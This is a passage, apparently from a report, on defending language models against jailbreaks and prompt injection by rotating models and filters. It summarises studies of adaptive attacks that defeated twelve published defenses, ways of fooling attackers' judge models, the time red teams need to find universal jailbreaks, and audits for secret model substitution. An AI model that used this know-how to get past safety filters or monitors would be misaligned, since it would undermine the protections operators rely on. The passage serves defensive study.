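Rotation works less well when jailbreaks carry over between models, but the carryover can help an operator who consults a second model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a very small model drafts 20 replies to each request before the main model sees it. The system refuses the request if a safety filter flags more than 15% of the drafts. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because the user never sees them.

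The system can catch a jailbreak even if it only sometimes works on the small model. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the filter recognizes every harmful draft, the system catches the attack 59% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the system catches the attack 98% of the time. Harmless requests almost never led to harmful drafts.

Cai and colleagues tested the design with attacks on three large open models. With a 125-million-parameter draft model, 32% fewer attacks got through on average than when the same filter read only the request. The reduction ranged from 8% for one attack method to 57% for another. The system still handled 98% of harmless requests correctly, the same as the filter alone.

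Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to write a jailbreak that works on the large model but not the small one, because the two divide text into different tokens. But if an operator used salting or rotation to make the large model's weaknesses unlike those of other models, jailbreaks built for the large model would be less likely to work on the small one, so this method would miss more of them.

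## Changing the safety filters

A safety filter can be far smaller than the model it protects, so an operator can retrain or replace it much more often. Operators can also pick a filter at random for each request, or keep the details of their filters secret.

### Chance, secrecy and updates

Suppose an operator has filters A, B and C, and an attacker has an input that gets past only A.

- **Random choice:** If the operator picks a filter at random with equal odds, the input keeps working on one request in three.
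- **Secrecy:** If the operator always uses A but tells nobody, the attacker can't practice on a copy of A or study its known weaknesses. Once the attacker finds a working input anyway, it works every time.
- **Updating:** If the operator notices the input and retrains A to recognize it, the input stops working for everyone, and the attacker has to find another.

Updating is the only one of these methods that removes the weakness, but it can't prevent the first use of a new attack, because somebody has to notice the attack first. Random choice and secrecy work from the first request. An operator can also combine these methods. For example, the random markers used against prompt injection are secrets that the operator replaces before anyone can reuse them. Keeping the design itself secret, however, violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

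### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defense. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with fixed collections of old attacks or general search methods not adjusted to the defense.

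| Type of defense | Defenses | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% on all three |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
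| Secrets | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. They do show that the original results were a poor guide to how well the defenses would stop new attacks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same test collection.

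In the automated tests, the attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An operator can withhold the score, so an outsider might do worse. But people also beat the defenses with less feedback. Nasr and colleagues organized a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search.

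Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

The study doesn't measure how much any defense increased the effort an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense works at all. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way a cipher is. Such a defense might still be useful to an operator who can cut off an attacker after a few tries.

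None of the twelve defenses relied mainly on random choice, so the results don't directly test it. Data Sentinel and MELON relied on secrets, and they failed in different ways.

Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, and the system rejects the text. Nasr and colleagues print a successful attack that does not use the key. Evans and colleagues would call this circumvention, and a new key for every request would not have stopped it.

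MELON runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute that the attacker is not supposed to know. If the agent takes the same action both times, it was probably responding to something it read rather than to the user. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, while one who knew the published design succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that succeed without it, but MELON's designers gave up that benefit when they published the design.

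### The argument that no fixed set of filters is enough

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof of a similar conclusion about fixed defenses: some prompt will always get past any finite set of safeguards. The proof, from NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev's paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

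Vassilev treats a set of filters as a checker C, which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 if p proves T. The theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The statement in the proof concerns the length of computer programs: "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". The argument has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
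2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all prompts and all proofs in order, stop at the first verified case and output that prompt.
4. That program has a fixed length, plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. For n = 1,000,000 this is only 20 extra bits. When n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

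The proof therefore limits what a checker can establish about the shortest program that produces a prompt. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that requires a further argument, because a filter can block a prompt without using any information about that program. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no jailbreak would get past it. The conclusion can hold only for filters that also let ordinary requests through, and the theorem doesn't include that condition.

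Other evidence supports the practical claim better. Vassilev also argues that people can express the same intent in practically unlimited ways, so a finite set of rules can't cover them all. The twelve broken defenses are consistent with that explanation.

Even taken at face value, the theorem gives no reason to change filters at random. It proves that a successful prompt exists, but it doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find one. Ten filters and a rule for choosing one at random are still a finite set, so the theorem would still apply to them.

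Vassilev recommends informed changes to the filters and does not discuss random ones. Operators should search for new adversarial prompts and add them to the rules, so that prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. This advice is practical and does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally to the updated rules. NIST's announcement adds that operators should limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The stated goal is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

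### Updating filters from observed attacks

Antivirus companies have long worked this way, trying to recognize each new virus soon after it appears rather than promising to stop every one. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco applies the method to attacks on language models.

Every night, Cisco's software collects research papers and security reports from the past 24 hours. It gives each reported attack a priority from 0 to 5:

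priority = (T + M/2 + S + E/2) / 3

T is the rating for the attack technique, M for the affected models, S for the source's credibility and E for how easily someone could carry out the attack. Human analysts review high-scoring reports. If an attack has a recognizable form, they write a signature, a text pattern that the filter can start blocking without retraining. Cisco also generates many examples of the attack to train its filter models, which takes longer but catches more variations.

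This protects best against attacks that are public but not yet widely used. The nightly collection won't include a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret, although Cisco also reviews what its filters catch and miss.

Cisco changes its filters often but treats unpredictable changes as a fault. A retrained filter may block a request that it used to allow, disrupting a customer's work. Cisco therefore tries each new version on real traffic before relying on it, to learn exactly what the change does, and keeps old versions so that it can switch back.

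*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates the detection of new attacks to address a weakness of fixed filters. LlamaGuard, a widely used open filter, caught 72% of harmful requests written in plain language, but between 12% and 50% when they were disguised by one of three jailbreak methods.

AdaptiveGuard is a small language model with 137 million parameters that labels each request safe or unsafe. It also measures how unusual the request is:

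d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that represents the request inside the model, μ is the average of those lists for safe or for unsafe training examples, and Σ measures how much the lists normally vary. The system calculates the request's distance to both averages and keeps the smaller distance. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training examples, the system treats the request as a new kind of attack and trains on it.

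Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on ten known types of jailbreak. They trained it on one example at a time and measured how many of 50 other examples of the same type it blocked. It reached its best result after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard, trained in the same way, needed a median of four. When they trained a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten types in sequence, it blocked every test example of each type once it had trained on that type. Learning new attacks barely changed its accuracy on ordinary language.

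"Two updates" means the filter usually learned to recognize a type of jailbreak from two examples. The test examples applied the same method to different harmful requests, and no attacker changed the method in response to the update. The result supports updating the filter as a defense against people who copy a known jailbreak, but not against someone who keeps inventing new ones. Yang and colleagues also used only examples that the system had already recognized as unusual.

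The automatic updates would be harder to trust if attacks were rare. In the detection test, about half the prompts were jailbreaks. The system caught 95.5% of them and, judging by its reported precision, also flagged about 3.5% of the other prompts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks. At the same rates, the system would flag about 96 jailbreaks and 3,500 ordinary requests. If it trained on all of these as examples of attacks, it would learn to block many harmless requests, so somebody would have to check them first, as Cisco's analysts do.

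### Blocking users who keep trying

An operator can also respond to the person instead of the attack. The paper *Gandalf the Red* draws on 279,000 attack attempts from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. It models both attackers who learn from each reply and ordinary users who share the same system, so a defense has to stop the attackers without driving away the ordinary users.

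*Gandalf the Red* (2025), Lakera's account of the research, reports that the defenses often stopped players on their first attempt, but players eventually got past all of them. Lakera's "adaptive defense" leaves the filters unchanged and uses session history to block suspicious users. Blocking users after four suspicious prompts, for example, greatly improved security with little effect on ordinary users. Lakera sells protection for language models, so it has an interest in this result.

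Lakera also found that combining different defenses helps a lot, because each is good at catching different attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not solve the problem. Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on the number of tries. Suppose each filter misses 20% of attack attempts, independently of the others, and the operator blocks a user after four failed tries.

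| Filters that an attempt must pass | Chance of success in 4 tries | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | Practically 100% |
| Three | 3% | Practically 100% |

The extra filters help a lot if the operator can limit the attacker's attempts, but hardly at all if the attacker can keep trying. Real filters share weaknesses, which reduces the benefit. An attacker can also open new accounts, so enforcing the limit depends on how well the operator can recognize the same person again.

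The effect on ordinary users depends on how long the system keeps its count of flags. Suppose the filters wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts and a user loses access after four flags. If the count resets each session, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts in a session has a 0.004% chance of losing access. If the count never resets, someone who sends 500 harmless prompts has a 74% chance.

### Giving attackers misleading feedback

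The attackers that Lakera describes learn from each reply, so a defender can also try to make the replies less informative. Automated attacks often use a second language model as a judge to score how close each reply comes to the forbidden goal. The attacker's software then revises the next message to raise the score.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites every reply before it leaves the operator's servers. The new wording keeps the meaning but makes a harmless reply look more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attacker's software then builds on replies that were not real progress, or stops because it mistakenly records a success. A separate check accepts a rewrite only if it and the original imply each other.

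Gong and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o with 159 harmful goals and five attack methods that work over several turns of a conversation.

| Defense | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 55.2% |
| QwenGuard, the best rival defense | 40.4% |
| D-Judge | 8.6% |

Attack success was measured on the model's original reply at the point where the attack ended, so D-Judge could not improve its results by fooling the judge used for scoring. SmoothLLM, which was built to disrupt machine-generated suffixes, barely helped against these attacks in ordinary language.

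Gong and colleagues tested attackers who adjusted to D-Judge, using the attack method that had done best against it, with a 17% success rate. Warning the judge about rewritten replies didn't raise that rate. When the attacker continued after the judge reported complete success, the rate rose to 30.8%, compared with 73% without a defense. About a quarter of the original benefit had therefore come from attackers stopping too soon.

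The attacker's choice of judge mattered more. In a test with a different scoring scale, D-Judge cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the attacker used GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. Better judges may weaken the defense further.

D-Judge works somewhat like the noise that Khan and colleagues added to an image classifier's scores, but its error is systematic, so repeating a measurement doesn't average it out as it would random noise. However, a future judge could learn to discount exaggerated wording. A version that made replies look less harmful also worked, though less well, with a success rate of 34.8%. Gong and colleagues suggest alternating between the two versions so that attackers can't rely on the scores in either direction. Choosing the version at random could be useful, but their suggestion is untested.

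The defense works only against attackers who learn from the defended system. Gong and colleagues expect it to fail against prompts already perfected on other models. It also doesn't fix the model's weaknesses, and rewriting a harmful reply doesn't change its meaning.

### How long it takes to find a general jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how much work these defenses create for skilled attackers. Its red team, which attacks models in order to find their weaknesses, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the team's leader, gave these approximate times:

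| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two subjects on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the difference between the two releases as 40-fold. The team needed only 10 minutes on the earlier model because an attack it already knew from public sources still worked. Part of the improvement may therefore come from updates blocking known attacks.

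Davies attributed the progress mainly to companies' investment in separate filters and additional safety training, and much less to models becoming more capable. The times were measured on whole systems, so they don't show how much each layer contributes or what account bans would add. Even so, the team had broken every model it tested, and Davies expected attackers to keep improving too.

Later results are mixed. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the lab's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The AI Security Institute had announced in February that it could generate universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak may therefore overstate the effort needed by an attacker who has such a tool.

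In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Jailbreaks for those two may still exist, but the gap shows that the choice of safeguards makes a large difference to an attacker's costs. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that developers already use.

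The time it takes to find a jailbreak matters more if the jailbreak doesn't last. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If it works for 90 days, the attacker needs less than five minutes of work per day of access. If the developer notices and closes each jailbreak after one day, and the next one takes just as long to find, the attacker needs seven hours of work per day of access. Choosing filters at random would make the jailbreak less reliable but leave it working for all 90 days.

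The AI Security Institute helps shorten that life by reporting its findings to the developers. It says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which made new universal jailbreaks possible.

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it chooses its safety filters at random, although one could be doing so without saying it. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI have described follow rules.

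## What changing models costs users and testers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a router to pick one of several models for each request, so the model could change in the middle of an ordinary conversation. OpenAI built the router to manage cost and quality, and soon afterwards also used it for safety handling. The router wasn't meant as a moving target defense, but it caused users and testers the same difficulty that deliberate rotation would have, because the product's behavior depended on a choice they couldn't see.

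### How GPT-5 chose a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions and a slower one that reasoned before answering. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, how hard the question was, whether it needed tools and whether the user explicitly asked the model to think harder. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models by hand. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the two models.

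Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a replacement for a menu of models he called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, also reports an economic reason for routing, which lets a provider keep using older models instead of discarding them.

The router chose a model based on the content of the request, which the user controls, whereas a moving target defense has to choose unpredictably. The reasoning model also resisted jailbreaks better than the fast one. When OpenAI tested both with known jailbreaks on requests about nonviolent crime, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the fast model. An operator who cared only about security would do better to send everything to the reasoning model.

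### What users objected to

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out that each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. Rotation requires this kind of withdrawal, but many ordinary users depended on the old models. Goldman reports that some had treated them as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that developers complained of worse performance. Others resented losing control over which model answered, and a few suspected OpenAI of deceiving them.

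OpenAI responded to the backlash within a week by bringing back GPT-4o for paying users, repairing faults in the router and raising usage limits. Altman also said that ChatGPT would show which model was in use, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A new menu let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

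A second dispute followed in September 2025. OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It said that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. One user complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers" in a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, answered that each switch lasted for only one message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

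### The retreat from automatic switching

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching. In December 2025, it stopped sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan to a reasoning model (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). With GPT-5.5, paying users could turn the switching on or off (OpenAI help pages). On September 14, 2026, OpenAI ended it for the Plus and Pro plans too, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*).

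Paying users now choose how much the model thinks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers still have an automatic thinking setting, and ChatGPT may switch models when someone reaches a usage limit.

In 2026, OpenAI also worked on making its quick and slow answers more alike in tone and behavior, so that asking for more thought would not feel like "switching to a different mode". A moving target defense needs variants that fail differently, even though users want them to behave alike. An operator could satisfy both only if the variants differed mainly in how they respond to attacks, which is what Vörös's salting aims for.

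The GPT-5 episode is weak evidence about how users would react to a security rotation, because OpenAI removed popular models, introduced a faulty router and changed the personality of a product people were attached to, all at once. Users might not notice a rotation among near-identical models, though such a rotation would probably do less to stop attackers.

### Drift behind an unchanged name

Consistency matters more to companies that build software on a model, because a small change in its output can break their programs. Many providers let them pin a version, which means requesting a dated release such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. Pinning also lets attackers keep probing the same version.

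The best-known study of such changes, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code. Its programming had not necessarily got worse, but software that ran the output directly would have failed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the result as an example of a model changing without a new version, although the study compared two versions.

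*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2023 study also asked the same version of each model the same questions twice, and the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. It also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed between the two tests.

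Pinning a model to a dated version doesn't guarantee the same behavior either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied how strongly an AI agent's preferences follow those of the model that evaluates it. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same test gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers confirmed that the procedure and version were the same, and concluded that only a silent update could explain the difference. But they could not inspect OpenAI's system, and a change in the software that runs the model could also alter its answers.

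*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a case of this second kind. In June, a pinned model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers later restored a comparable setup, it reasoned before answering in every run. One component of the bias they were measuring had halved, but a related one had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

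Differences between servers can also hide faults from the provider. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic explained in a postmortem that September that it runs Claude on several types of hardware, and that the faults caused different symptoms at different rates on each, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. At that rate, a tester would need to send about 373 random requests for a 95% chance of reaching an affected server at least once.

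### Measuring a change in a system that varies anyway

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of drift between version t and the next:

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)).

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. The tester estimates D by running the same requests on both versions. Comparing the outcomes shows which requests somebody should inspect, but a high D doesn't necessarily mean the update is bad.

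Randomization makes this measure harder to use. Suppose an operator chooses at random, for each request, between two models that disagree on 20% of requests, and each model always treats a given request the same way. If a tester runs the whole set twice, the two runs will use different models for about half the requests, so outcomes will differ on about 10% of all requests even though neither model has changed. That variation could easily hide an update that changes 3% of outcomes. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own updated version, but only if they know which model gave each answer.

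### Two calculations

FlexLLM, the defense that draws new decoding settings for each request, shows how quickly the number of variants can grow. The grid of settings that Chen and colleagues searched has 19 temperatures, 7 values of top_p, 6 of top_k and 5 maximum reply lengths:

19 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 3,990 settings.

Testing each setting on 50 prompts takes 199,500 runs, or almost two million with the ten samples per prompt that *The Instability of Safety* recommends before deployment. Every change to the model would require a new round of tests, and varying the system prompt as well would multiply the total.

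A tester who wants only the average failure rate doesn't need to test every combination of settings. About 1,800 randomly drawn runs are enough to measure a failure rate near 5% to within one percentage point, however many combinations there are. But an average can hide a weak variant that rarely comes up.

Suppose one variant fails 10% of the time and serves 5% of requests. A random request then has a 0.5% chance of producing that failure, and the number of independent tests n needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

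1 − (1 − 0.005)^n ≥ 0.95.

A tester who cannot select the weak variant needs 598 tests. Selecting it directly gives the tester a 10% chance of seeing a failure on each test and reduces the number needed to 29.

The advantage of direct access depends on how many variants are in the pool. If there are only two, testing each one 29 times takes 58 tests, about a tenth as many as testing through random requests. If there are twenty that each serve 5% of requests, and the tester doesn't know which is weak, testing all of them takes 580, which is almost as many as random requests would take. Direct access is still useful in that case because it shows which variant failed. A tester who sees one failure in 600 random requests knows that something is wrong but not what to repair. Lucas and colleagues made a similar complaint about random image classifiers.

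### Who can tell which model answered

AI companies can test every variant of their own models directly. OpenAI, for example, published separate jailbreak results for GPT-5's two main models. Outside testers depend on the access the company gives them. OpenAI let software developers use GPT-5's reasoning models directly, so they could test those models without going through the router. Someone testing ChatGPT as an ordinary user would have received responses from a mixture of models.

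Even published descriptions can leave it unclear which model users get. OpenAI's release notes of October 7, 2026, list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free ChatGPT users, while its help page on models lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

Researchers have developed ways to check from the outside which model a service is running, mainly to catch providers that charge for one model and secretly use a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists randomized substitution as one tactic that could defeat these checks. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, covers providers that answer only some requests with the cheaper model. Honest providers run the same model with different decoding settings and system prompts, usually without documenting them, so an auditor can't treat every unusual reply as evidence of cheating.

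The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends about 200 prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each reply.
3. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the surprise scores average out to about zero, which removes differences that affect all the replies.
4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and reports the provider if there are too many.

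For a reply with tokens t = 1, 2, and so on, the score is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

The surprise s_t is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and H_t and σ_t² are the expected value and variance of s_t. A score of 3 therefore means the reply was three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one. The limit on the number of such replies comes from running the same procedure on the real model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

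The audit's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 services that appeared to be honest. When a different model secretly answered 10% of the requests, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by the model's own developer. With default settings, it never detected this substitute when it answered 10% of requests, even with 400 requests. Closely related models are therefore the hardest substitutes to detect and the most likely to share weaknesses.

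*API-TAIL* works only if the auditor has the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or the GPT models in ChatGPT. It also can't show whether an operator who secretly answers some requests with another model is trying to confuse attackers or save money, because the pattern is the same either way. The operator could remove the suspicion by publishing the list of models in the pool, which wouldn't weaken a defense that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

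### What European rules ask for after an update

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives some developers a formal reason to test before they switch models. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign it and offer the most advanced models assess each model's most serious risks and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they consider those risks acceptable.

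Signatories have to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. The code's examples include further training that changes what the model can do, and access to new tools. If a signatory plans to release a change that would materially undermine the explanation, it has to complete the new risk assessment and the updated report first.

An operator that rotated among a few models it had already assessed would probably not trigger this duty with every switch, but one that built a substantially different model every week could trigger it every week. Small updates to filters would seldom trigger it unless they weakened the protection the report relied on.

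### Side effects of existing defenses

Defenses can also make a model less useful or more expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. None rotates models, but two alter the user's request. SmoothLLM takes a vote over randomly altered copies, and Retokenization splits the text into different tokens. The table compares these two with Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, and PPL, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. The first two columns of results are averages over all six models, and the last is an average over the three with published scores.

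| Defense | Unsafe requests answered | Harmless requests with sensitive wording refused | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 5% | 72% |
| SmoothLLM | 17% | 9% | 57% |
| Retokenization | 21% | 19% | 54% |
| Self-Defend | 2% | 43% | 44% |
| PPL | 18% | 17% | 72% |

Retokenization even led four of the six models to answer more unsafe requests. SmoothLLM improved safety slightly, but it raised delays and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 because the model has to answer several copies of every request. Changing characters at random is probably especially harmful in math problems, where one wrong digit changes the answer.

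The unsafe requests in this test were direct questions, not jailbreaks, so the first column doesn't measure the protection SmoothLLM was designed to give against machine-generated suffixes. The drawbacks in the other columns affect ordinary users no matter how well a defense stops attacks.

Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters such as PPL for general-purpose assistants because PPL hardly affected accuracy on their benchmarks. But PPL refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests in a second collection they tested, which would make an assistant nearly unusable.

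### Why operators adopted few moving defenses

The same thing happened earlier in computer security. In *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, Sandia researchers noted that more than ten years of work on moving target defense had produced few widely adopted methods apart from address space layout randomization. They suspected, though they had not surveyed operators, that most of the other methods disrupted users and administrators as well as attackers, so the added security didn't justify the inconvenience.

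Their proposed remedy was to list everything that users, administrators and attackers each depend on, then change only what attackers need and the others don't. To compare defenses, they rate the difficulty d of each step an attacker must take on a scale up to m, and combine the steps as

c = m − m × Π((m − d)/m),

where the product runs over all the steps. Two steps that are each half as hard as possible give a combined difficulty of 75% of the maximum. A good defense raises this number for the attacker's easiest route and barely changes it for everyone else.

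Memory addresses fit this description well. An attacker has to know where a program's parts are in memory, but the program finds them automatically, without the user's involvement. The Sandia researchers estimated that randomizing the addresses reduces performance by less than 1%. The random markers used against prompt injection have the same advantage, because users don't need to know them.

Swapping the model itself affects ordinary users as well as jailbreakers. Both send text to the same interface and rely on the model responding as it did yesterday, so any change that makes replies less predictable for one group does the same for the other. The exception would be a change that affects only how the model handles harmful requests.

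### Ways to limit the costs

Defenders of rotation can reply that many of these problems come from switching models carelessly. An operator can log which variant answered each request, so that engineers can trace a failure to the variant that produced it and compare each variant with its earlier versions. The operator can keep this log private. Telling users which model answered would also show attackers which variant their input worked against, but if the operator picks a variant at random for each request, attackers still can't choose the next one.

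The operator can also make random choices reproducible by calculating which variant to use from a secret key and the request number. The sequence looks random to anyone without the key, but the operator can repeat any choice later. The operator could let an auditor working under an agreement do the same, or just let the auditor select a variant. In the example with two variants, this would reduce 598 tests to 58.

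Reproducing the choice of model doesn't guarantee exactly the same reply, because replies vary somewhat even at temperature 0 and the software that runs a model can change even when its weights don't. But the operator would at least know which variant to investigate.

Staged releases limit the harm from a bad update. The operator first gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and keeps the old version ready, as Cisco does with its filters. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to reveal changes, and on a fresh set, to show how the system handles new inputs. Testers can't safely shorten this work by checking only the answers most likely to get worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no indicator that reliably identifies those answers across updates.

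Careful releases take time, though, and a moving target defense depends on changing models quickly. If an operator needs two weeks to release a model safely, it can't release a new one every three days. Attackers whose accounts still use the old version can also keep exploiting it until the rollout ends. The operator could test a pool of models in advance and switch among them quickly, but it would then have to maintain all of them, and attackers could study each one whenever it came back into service.
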